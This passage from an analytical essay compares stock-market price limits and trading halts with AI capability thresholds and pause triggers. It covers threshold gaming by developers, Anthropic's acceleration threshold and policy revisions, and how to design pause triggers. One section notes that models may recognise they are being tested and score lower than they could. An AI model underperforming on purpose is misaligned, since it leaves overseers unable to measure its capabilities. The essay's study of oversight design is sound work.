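3. The next morning, the viewers buy at 11.20 and the speculators sell to them. The speculators make 0.25 yuan a share, or about 0.20 after costs, which comes to 200,000 yuan.
4. Over the following months, the price drifts back to 10.80. The viewers have lost 0.40 yuan a share.

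The people who sold to the speculators on the first day missed a better price the next morning, but they still received more than the share was worth.

The plan can fail if too many owners sell. The share might then close at 10.65 and open the next day at 10.60, and the speculators would lose 0.40 yuan a share after costs. That is twice what they hoped to make, so they need to succeed more than two times in three to profit. Wan and colleagues found that from 2000 to 2011, about 65% of Chinese shares that reached their upper limit during the day closed there. Of those, 79% opened higher the next day.

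The viewers' reasoning is sensible, because a limit often does hold an asset's price below its new value. They overlook only the possibility that somebody pushed the price up to the limit.

### What large investors did in Shenzhen

*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) looked for this strategy in account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange for 2012 to 2015. (Ting Chen is not the Chen of the leverage model.) The paper grouped individual investors by the average value of their shares in the previous year. Investors in the top group held more than 10 million yuan, about $1.6 million at the time.

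When an ordinary share closed at its 10% upper limit, these large investors bought a net 0.69% of its tradable shares. The next day they sold 0.51%, about three quarters of what they had bought. Investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the day of the hit and bought the day after. Institutions such as mutual funds bought on both days. According to CUHK Business School's *Do Daily Price Limits Stabilize Stock Markets?*, 83.6% of the large investors who bought on the day of a hit sold the next day, so a few unusual accounts can't explain the pattern.

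Reaching the limit made a big difference to the next day's price. The table shows average returns on Shanghai and Shenzhen shares relative to those of similar companies. Each return is the sum of the figures that Chen, Gao and colleagues report for separate periods.

| How the share closed | Next opening | After 2 trading days | After 120 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 10% upper limit | +2.44% | +2.59% | −1.2% |
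| Up 9% to just under 10% | −0.51% | −0.70% | −3.7% |
| Up 8% to 9% | −0.64% | −0.75% | −3.2% |

A share that closed at the limit opened almost three percentage points higher the next day, on average, than one that fell just short. This gap gives speculators a reason to push a price that is near the limit up to it. Large investors also bought shares that closed up 8% or 9% and sold them the next day, but in much smaller amounts. Some of these trades may have been failed attempts to reach the limit.

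The later fall is weaker evidence that limits distort prices, because large rises tended to reverse whether or not the shares had hit the limit. From the second day to the 120th, shares that had hit the limit lost about 3.8%, and those that had just missed it lost about 3.0%. Only the shares that had hit the limit jumped on the next day.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also found that shares fell further when large investors had bought more of them on the day they hit the price limit. Over the next 120 days, the average purchase was associated with returns 2.27 percentage points lower than the same purchase on an ordinary day. Because purchases by large investors predict higher returns on ordinary days, the net fall is about 1.3%.

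The jump at the next opening does not prove manipulation either. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) models a market in which unfilled orders at the limit carry over to the next day, so the price tends to keep moving in the same direction even if new shocks are random and nobody manipulates it. The account records are more persuasive because they show who bought and how soon they sold.

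### A tighter limit on troubled companies

Large investors might behave this way after any big price rise, even without a limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this using a rule for companies in financial trouble. A company that reports losses for two years in a row generally receives "special treatment" status, which narrows its daily price limit from 10% to 5%. Investors can usually foresee this two or three months ahead, so they learn little about the company from the change itself.

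The study compared 119 such shares in the 60 days before and after the change. Before the change, when a share rose more than 5% in a day, large investors bought 0.11% of the tradable shares and bought slightly more the next day. Afterwards, when a share hit its new 5% limit, they bought 0.15% that day and sold 0.05% the next. They sold on the second day only after the limit was tightened, which is good evidence that the limit changed their behaviour.

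The price results are harder to interpret. From the 11th to the 120th day after a share hit its limit, prices reversed by 17.4 percentage points more than they had after large rises in the earlier period. Ordinary shares that hit their limit lost only about 3% over the same days, so other changes around the new status probably contributed.

Rises of more than 4% in a day also became more common under the tighter limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the limit can amplify large price moves. But part of the increase could have occurred because a share that would have risen 10% in one day now needs two days, and rises more than 4% on each.

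Darby, Zhang and Zhang provide some support from a wider sample, covering all shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2010 to 2017. They found that very large trades made extreme price moves worse, and that binding price limits increased this effect. They attribute these trades to institutions, whereas the Shenzhen account data point to wealthy individuals.

### Where the next day's buyers come from

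The strategy works only if new buyers arrive the next morning. Seasholes and Wu (2007), in *Predictable behavior, profits, and attention*, studied 2,442 upper-limit hits in Shanghai between January 2001 and July 2003. They found that individuals were net sellers on the day of a hit and net buyers the day after. In Ningbo, a city for which they had complete trading records, 66% of purchases after a hit were the investor's first purchase of that share, compared with 48% normally.

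Limit hits attracted fewer buyers when many occurred on the same day. Individuals' purchases exceeded their sales by about 6% of their total trading in those shares after days with five or fewer hits, but there was no significant excess after days with more than 100. *Do Top 10 Lists of Daily Stock Returns Attract Investor Attention?* better isolates the effect of publicity by comparing shares that all hit their limits in Shanghai. Those that appeared in a list of the day's ten best performers attracted more attention and earned higher returns than those that didn't.

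Seasholes and Wu identified 7,878 accounts that had repeatedly bought during limit hits and sold the same number of shares the next day. These traders made an average of 1.16% overnight, or 0.71% after costs, and lost money on about a quarter of the days. Their combined net purchases averaged 5.1 million yuan per hit, which implies a total profit after costs of very roughly 36,000 yuan ($4,400) per hit. These figures may overstate what a newcomer could expect, because the sample includes only accounts that used the strategy at least five times and so leaves out anyone who lost money and gave up sooner.

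Individuals who bought the day after a stock hit its price limit lost 0.88% over the next five trading days. Seasholes and Wu also count a 1.46% loss for those who sold on the day of the hit, but this was a gain they missed by selling, and more than half of it would have disappeared within a week if they had kept their shares.

### Pushing the price or waiting at the limit

Some of these traders placed most of their orders after the price had already reached the limit. On days when a share hit its upper limit, ten accounts in Ningbo, part of a group that a Chinese newspaper had written about in 2003, placed less than 5% of that day's orders before the price first reached the limit and 58% in the five minutes afterwards. Their buying could have helped keep the share at its limit until the close, but it can't explain why the price got there.

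This casts doubt on the Shenzhen researchers' claim on VoxChina that such trading causes the magnet effect. Their daily totals can't show whether large investors bought before or after the price reached the limit. Wan and colleagues report that trades became smaller as prices approached the upper limit, and suggest that small investors were rushing in. However, large investors could also have split their orders.

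The evidence that some traders profit from limits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause many of the hits.

### Limits as a defence against manipulation

Other economists see price limits as a response to manipulation. *Why Do Price Limits Exist in Stock Markets?* (Kim and Park, 2010) presents a model in which limits can deter manipulators. The model predicts that regulators will adopt limits where manipulation is likely, and international data fit this prediction. Kenneth Kim also co-wrote the 1997 Tokyo study that criticised price limits.

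*Are price limits really bad for equity markets?* (Deb, Kalev and Marisetty, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion from 43 markets. Limits were more likely where trading was costly for regulators to monitor because companies disclosed less, corruption was worse, or the legal system worked less well.

A price limit could plausibly deter an ordinary pump-and-dump scheme, in which manipulators drive up a price and then sell to latecomers. Under a 10% daily limit, raising a share's price by 50% takes at least five days, so the manipulators must tie up their money for longer and the regulator has more time to notice.

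If Kim and Park are right, a country with both price limits and a lot of manipulation may have adopted the limits because of the manipulation. Comparisons between countries can't easily distinguish this from limits encouraging manipulation. The Shenzhen study is better evidence of whether limits encourage it, because the study follows the same shares before and after their limits changed. Both explanations could be true, since a limit can make it harder to raise a price by 50% while also giving traders a new way to make 2% overnight.

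There is also evidence that limits reduce volatility and speculation. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* (Kim, Liu and Yang, 2013) compared periods with and without limits in China and found that limits moderated temporary volatility and abnormal trading. However, Shanghai's main period without limits was from 1992 to 1996, when its stock exchange was only a few years old, so the comparison also reflects many other changes in the market.

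*Price Bands and Their Effects on Equity Markets* (2023) found that price limits significantly reduced the price variability of newly listed shares in India. The working-paper version, *Speculation, Price Limits and IPO Markets*, by Gatchev, Seth and colleagues, found that speculators bought fewer of these shares once the limits applied. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which makes it more convincing than the Chinese comparison.

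### What made the exploitation possible

Because the limit was public, speculators knew exactly which price they needed to reach. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that speculators could do this without conspiring. Each could see that a share was already up 8% and buy it, and their separate purchases could together push the price to the limit.

The speculators could also expect buyers the next day, because small investors reliably bought after a share hit its limit, especially when few other shares drew their attention. Without these buyers, the speculators would have had to sell to people who knew the share was overpriced.

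To create a hit, a trader or group also had to be large enough to move the price. Size is an advantage here because the trader wants to reach the limit, whereas in the theory of the magnet effect, a large trader holds back to avoid triggering a halt. The Ningbo accounts show that traders could also profit from hits that others had caused, if they could buy before the close.

Finally, the traders' payoff depended on the price reaching the limit. Pushing a stock from a 9.9% rise to a 10% rise costs little but can change the next day's price by far more than 0.1%. An AI developer gaming a capability threshold would more often want to stay below it, but could also gain a lot from a small change in a measurement.

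Other market rules can create similar opportunities. Finshots' *How traders allegedly gamed CAS* describes allegations about India's closing auction, which sets final share prices. A firm holding options that would gain if the SENSEX share index fell allegedly placed sell orders worth about 1.45 billion rupees, then cancelled almost all of them within three seconds. The firm knew when the exchange would calculate a price that affected its payoff, although the auction had no daily price limit to exploit.

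### How much depends on China's rules

All the direct evidence of investors exploiting daily limits in this way comes from mainland China, where two other rules shape the strategy. One is that investors generally can't resell shares until the day after they buy them, according to *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026). Speculators therefore have to hold their shares overnight, and the next day's buyers can't sell that day if they change their minds.

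Short selling was also difficult, so few people could bet against an overpriced share. This probably explains why large investors did not use the reverse strategy at the lower limit. They sold on the day a share hit the lower limit and kept selling the next day.

China's limits have since changed. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, uses limits of just under 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the part of the market a share belongs to. Pushing a share up 20% should usually cost more than pushing it up 10%, but reaching the higher limit might also attract more attention. The older studies can't show which effect is larger.

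Gao, Jiang and colleagues found that shares that rise one day tend to rise the next in several emerging markets but seldom in developed ones, and they attribute this pattern in China to new investors. Other emerging markets may have similar investors, which could leave their price limits open to the same strategy, but researchers would need account records like Shenzhen's to find out whether anyone uses it.

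## How AI thresholds can be gamed or missed

Unlike the speculators who pushed Chinese shares up to their limits, an AI developer that would have to stop at a threshold usually wants to stay just below it. Threshold gaming means changing a product, a measurement or a definition so that a threshold does not count as reached. A developer can design the model to fit under the limit, choose a measurement that gives a low figure, or rewrite the limit. But we can't tell from a result just below a threshold whether the developer did any of these, because it may have been honest about something that nobody can measure well.

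### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The clearest case of designing products around a limit comes from computer chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

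Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, based on its newer H100. The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's limit, but Nvidia could still sell it in China because its data rate was below the limit for data exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, after its engineers found ways to cope with the slower connections.

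In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate limit. The new rule covered any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, and some data-centre chips with lower scores, depending on their performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. After the rule changed, Nvidia redesigned its chips again.

| Redesigned chip | Limit | Its value | Original chip's value |
|---|---|---|---|
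| A800 | Data rate of 600 | 400 | A100: 600 |
| H800 | Data rate of 600 | 400 | H100: 900 |
| RTX 4090D, for gaming | Processing score of 4,800 | About 4,700 | RTX 4090: about 5,300 |
| H20 | Processing score of 2,400 at its density | 2,368 | H100: about 15,800 |

Nvidia broke no rule, and it said openly that the A800 met the government's test. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would control that chip the next day.

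A product just under a limit does not prove that the limit has failed. The H800 lost little that mattered, but the H20 had about 85% less processing performance than the H100, even though it was only 1.3% below the limit. Because the rule did not count memory speed, Nvidia could partly make up for this with faster memory than the H100's, which helps customers run finished models.

In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or data rate. By July, it had told Nvidia it would grant licences. In January 2026, it agreed to consider sales of much stronger chips case by case if their processing scores were below 21,000 and their memory speeds were below a second limit. These chips included Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800. By then, trade policy had changed the limit by much more than Nvidia's engineers had ever changed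 a chip to get under it.

Nvidia published the specifications of both the original and the redesigned chips, so anyone can see what it changed. But outsiders rarely know what AI model a developer would have built without a threshold.

### Whether models bunch below compute thresholds

Laws based on training computation create a similar opportunity. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. If developers were limiting training computation to avoid these laws, unusually many models would fall just below the thresholds and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, economists found far more companies with 49 employees than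 with 50.

Trimming a model would be easy. A common estimate of a language model's training computation is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU limit. With 16 trillion tokens it takes 9.6 × 10²⁴. The developer would lose 6% of its data and probably very little capability.

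There is no good evidence of bunching at these limits so far, and there will probably not be much. The leading companies train models with far more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, a year before the EU's duties began. A company that wants the best model is unlikely to train a weaker one to avoid assessments and reports. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below the limits, since those duties cost them relatively more, but California exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less from most of its requirements. If crossing the limit meant a pause, large companies would have a much stronger reason to stay below it.

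The data that could reveal bunching are also poor. Leading developers now seldom publish their training computation, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would blur any cluster near a limit. Official figures can be imprecise too, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵.

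A good test would need exact computation totals for models on both sides of the limit, counted the same way, and ideally the totals developers had planned before the law passed. Developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the limit, but not when it stays below. However, most developers of general-purpose models must keep a record of the computation they used, so EU officials could ask for the totals for models below the limit.

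They would also need several years of data. Suppose 20 models a year fall between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about two would land within 20% below the limit and two within 25% above it. If one developer trimmed its model to get under the limit, there would be three below and one above, but chance alone would put at least three of the four below 31% of the time. After five years at that rate, there would be 15 below and 5 above. Chance alone would put at least 15 of the 20 below only about 2% of the time.

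### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether progress has doubled, which is far harder to measure than a chip's data rate. The company measures this itself. In an outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative.

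Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on August 14 and covered its models up to July 15. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less conviction, because models scored so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

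Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

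Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its prospectus:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
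- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns expected progress rather than a single model.

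Anthropic's August report looks more like selective presentation of an uncertain result than an attempt to hide a crossing. The best evidence that Anthropic chose a favourable measurement is the difference between the two versions of the report. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described its central estimate, but the public version didn't make clear enough how close the call was. But Anthropic gave METR the figures that revealed this, and it announced the crossing itself three months later. Its incentives were also mixed, since a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a known risk, and rapid progress may appeal to investors.

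### How much the choice of measurement matters

METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

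Other reasonable choices give quite different answers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 after METR included recent models that Anthropic used internally but had not released.

| Data and method | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the recent internal models | About 1.7 |
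| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. A developer could therefore find a respectable method that put the result on whichever side of 2 it wanted.

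Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal polls, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Anthropic's example illustrates Cotra's argument. Computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. That progress depends on both researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must become 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra gives a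 range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

A threshold of "twice as fast" therefore means little unless it specifies what has to double. Anthropic's policy does specify this, but it compares progress both with the past and with a world without AI's help, and the two comparisons can give different results. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from a rate of 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be twice as fast as in the past, which meets the threshold, but only 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI, which does not.

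This simplifies METR's guess, but it shows how careful people could disagree. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

### Why one figure near a limit proves little

An estimated acceleration of 1.97, just below a threshold of 2, could easily be an honest mistake that misses a real crossing, rather than manipulation. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.1, and honest estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 37% of them will fall below 2, and about 12% will fall between 1.9 and 2.

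A long series of results below the limit would be stronger evidence of gaming than a single one. If the true value were exactly at the limit, honest estimates would fall below it about half the time, and ten independent estimates would all do so only about once in 1,024 attempts. But a developer's estimates are not independent. The developer may reuse the same tests and assumptions each time, so an honest error could push all ten in the same direction.

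Records of how the developer reached its figure would be better evidence, just as account records revealed more than prices did in Shenzhen. The developer's records might show that it changed its method after seeing an unwelcome result, or ran several analyses and reported only the lowest figure.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if the aim is to avoid a race, but the redactions mean the public must trust METR's judgement on whether the threshold was crossed in July. The public has even less information about the forecasts behind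 the November finding.

### What the finding required

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The company must delay only if it has a clear lead or if every competitor at this level has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its plans at this level include ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Many of these plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

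The finding leaves some doubt about whether Anthropic must obtain outside review. The requirement covers only heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, but Anthropic met the threshold based on expected progress and did not say that any existing model had crossed it. Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not yet apply, although METR has reviewed its reports anyway. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

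Anthropic had little reason to avoid announcing the threshold crossing because the immediate consequences were small. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave if the same finding forced it to stop.

### Rules rewritten close to a threshold

A developer that writes its own rules can change them as it approaches a threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

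The revision made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly said that its security did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. These are the employees who could most easily steal the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it.

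Anthropic's reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a general method of defeating the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees were capable of theft. This is plausible but incomplete, because a thief could publish the weights and give many people an unguarded model. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the requirement to what it could achieve, though it may also have looked closely at the requirement only when the requirement was about to take effect.

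Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold on July 8, 2026, a week before the date on which METR thinks a crossing was plausible. The revision narrowed the threshold at a convenient time by excluding a constant rate of progress, however much AI contributed to it. But Anthropic published its reasoning, and the change probably made little difference to the later finding, because progress had sped up.

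The most consequential rewrite came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for accelerated research, which applied if Anthropic observed or projected two years of average progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated this as a 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, increase in effective computing power. Crossing the threshold would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic considered some of the higher security levels out of reach for a single company, so a finding like November's could have forced a pause under that policy.

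Even that policy had an exception that let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. But in February, nine months before meeting the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that the promise itself applies only in certain conditions.

None of this establishes why Anthropic made the changes. A threshold can be badly worded, and a company often discovers this only when applying it. If a developer is correcting honest mistakes in its rules, some corrections should make the rules stricter, so the direction of the changes is a useful check.

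### Acting before a crossing is certain

Anthropic has sometimes leaned towards caution. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out, but had not established, that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make weapons. Its 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was still far enough below. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw that it might have to do this for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

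Another footnote let the Responsible Scaling Officer hold back a model that was just below a threshold by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective computing power until the safeguards were ready.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

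These examples suggest that developers don't always exploit doubt in their own favour. However, the filters and better security were fairly cheap, and the companies could still release their products. A developer that would have to stop all its training has a much stronger reason to demand proof first, particularly if its competitors could carry on.

Anthropic's current policy also lets the company wait for more certainty than its 2025 rule did. The automated-research threshold is met if Anthropic "determines" that one of the two conditions holds, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic "concludes" that it has crossed the threshold. Under the 2025 rule, a plausible crossing in July would probably have triggered the safeguards because Anthropic could not have ruled it out, whereas under the current policy the company could wait until it was more certain. This change in the burden of proof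 could delay the response by months even if the threshold number stayed the same.

### Crossings that nobody notices in time

Developers can also miss a threshold without gaming it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the problem in the title of their November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Once models score near the maximum on a test, a large improvement can look like a small one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and score lower than they could.

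Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that it had overlooked a gap in its misuse classifiers for eleven months. If a rule lets work continue once safeguards are in place, a developer could honestly report that it had met the requirement when it had not.

Measurements of progress also arrive late. By the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research behind the new models is finished, and those models may be helping to build their successors. Some of the most capable models are never released, so outsiders who look only at public products can detect the speedup even later.

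In November, Anthropic addressed this problem by counting progress it expected as well as progress it had observed. This can trigger a response earlier, but expected progress is harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine the data behind the August estimate. In its prospectus, however, Anthropic did not specify which future models its finding depended on, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

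## How to design a pause trigger in light of the evidence

Designing an AI pause involves most of the same choices as designing a trading halt. Markets offer some evidence on these choices, but it often comes from only two exchanges or a single crisis, and applying any of it to AI is an inference.

### A public or a hidden level

Only about half of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined publish the levels that trigger a halt. Exchanges that hide them usually say secrecy stops people from triggering halts on purpose. But traders may be more willing to stay in a falling market if they know when trading will halt and for how long.

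In *Managing Excess Volatility*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues compared Germany's Xetra, which hides the price levels that trigger an interruption, with the Madrid exchange, which publishes them. Disclosure made no significant difference to volatility or liquidity after an interruption. One likely reason is that traders can work out hidden levels. Using only the trades just before each interruption, the researchers estimated more than 81% of Madrid's levels to within a quarter of a percentage point. Two exchanges are too few to show that secrecy never helps, but the estimates show that levels are hard to keep secret.

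AI developers could discover a hidden threshold in the same way. If a regulator allows a model that scores 140 on a test and stops one that scores 150, the threshold must lie between those scores. If-then commitments are meant to ensure that developers have safeguards ready in time, and hiding the threshold makes that harder.

Hiding the test questions makes more sense. AI Futures Project recommends measuring capabilities partly with private tests, so that developers can't tune their models to them. Regulators could also test on random dates, to stop developers from keeping a model weak until the inspectors leave. They would have to test often, though, because testing on one day in 30 on average would catch a month-long breach only about 64% of the time.

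### Fixed rules or discretion

The US market-wide halt starts automatically, but exchange staff have also long halted individual shares at their own discretion. *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) compared the two approaches, and Subrahmanyam restated the argument in a 2012 review for the UK government. Unlike a price trigger, exchange staff can consider more than the price and step in only when liquidity has run out. Traders also find it harder to rush ahead of a halt they can't predict, so discretion should weaken the magnet effect. But investors may lose trust in a market if they think its halts are arbitrary. Subrahmanyam suggested giving exchanges a discretionary power that they would rarely use.

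*Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Kim, Yagüe and Yang, 2003) compares discretionary suspensions with daily price limits in Spain, which had both. Volatility stayed the same after suspensions but rose after shares hit their price limits. Bid-ask spreads narrowed after suspensions and widened after shares hit the lower limit. However, the regulator usually gave a reason for a suspension and waited for companies to release their news, while limit hits often had no clear cause. The suspended companies were also larger. Better information may therefore explain the result more than discretion does. The paper also describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which prices adjusted to news more slowly with halts than with price limits, although all the participants had the same information.

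Discretion is also hard for outsiders to check. Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018), in *Why can’t I trade?*, found that US exchanges halted at least five shares on 97% of trading days between 2012 and 2015, yet how the exchanges decided on these halts remained a "mystery".

The argument for discretion is stronger in AI than in markets, because test results are harder to interpret than prices. A fixed score could stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. But the developers who now have this discretion usually lose money by pausing. Officials could be given the discretion instead, but AI Futures Project warns that subjective risk assessments are more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent governments.

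A compromise is to start a pause by rule and allow judgement afterwards. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests automatic circuit breakers, because a central body might act too slowly, and limits that tighten on a preset schedule unless officials override them. Officials could keep the power to start a pause early or extend it, but should have to publicly justify cancelling one. Subrahmanyam's reasoning about information applies well to AI. The Spanish results are much less relevant, because news suspensions have no close counterpart in AI.

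### One level or several

China's two closely spaced levels are the main warning against setting the trigger for a long closure just beyond the trigger for a short halt. For AI thresholds, the most important spacing is the time it takes to get from one level to the next. Suppose the first level requires safeguards that take four months to build, and the second stops all training until they are ready. The levels must then be at least four months apart. If research might double in speed along the way, they must be at least eight months apart at today's speed. The gap in test scores must also be larger than the tests' likely error, or a model could appear to cross both levels at once.

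Setting the first level low gives more warning but causes more interruptions. In the European data, interruptions with narrower price ranges reduced volatility more. But Xetra, where most ranges were about 3%, had around two and a half times as many interruptions as Madrid, where ranges started at 4%. An AI threshold that often stopped harmless work would probably soon lose political support.

A trigger with more levels can make each step smaller. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on computing power for research, with a tax below it that rises as a company uses more. A company would gain little by rushing past any one point or staying just below it. The proposal favours taxes for harms that grow gradually and caps for those that could appear suddenly. But the government would have to keep raising the tax, because companies will be willing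 to pay more as AI becomes more valuable.

The market evidence on spacing is very limited, since it comes mostly from a few days in China. The argument for leaving enough time to build safeguards does not depend on that evidence.

### One company or all of them

Traders can easily move to a linked market that stays open. According to Subrahmanyam's 2012 review, Chicago's price limits on index futures sent much more trading to New York in October 1989, which may have made the limits more harmful. During the Flash Crash of 2010, Chicago's futures exchange halted trading but the NYSE did not. Guillaumie and colleagues report that, in a 2016 survey, only six of the 15 exchanges running both share and derivatives markets coordinated their halts. Critics of coordination argue that each market needs a rule that suits it.

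One of the better-supported lessons for AI is that a pause needs to cover competing developers, as a trading halt needs to cover linked markets, because developers can also gain when a rival stops. But deciding who must stop is separate from deciding who can trigger the stop. A leader gains most from reaching the threshold first if its own crossing pauses everyone.

Subrahmanyam recommends triggering a general halt only after large price moves on more than one exchange, so that one freak trade can't stop every market. An AI rule could similarly wait until two developers had crossed the threshold. This would prevent the leading developer from triggering a pause for its rivals by itself, but would also leave it free to build more dangerous models until a second developer crossed the threshold. Requiring two independent tests of the same model would protect against errors without waiting for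 a second developer.

### How long to stop and when to resume

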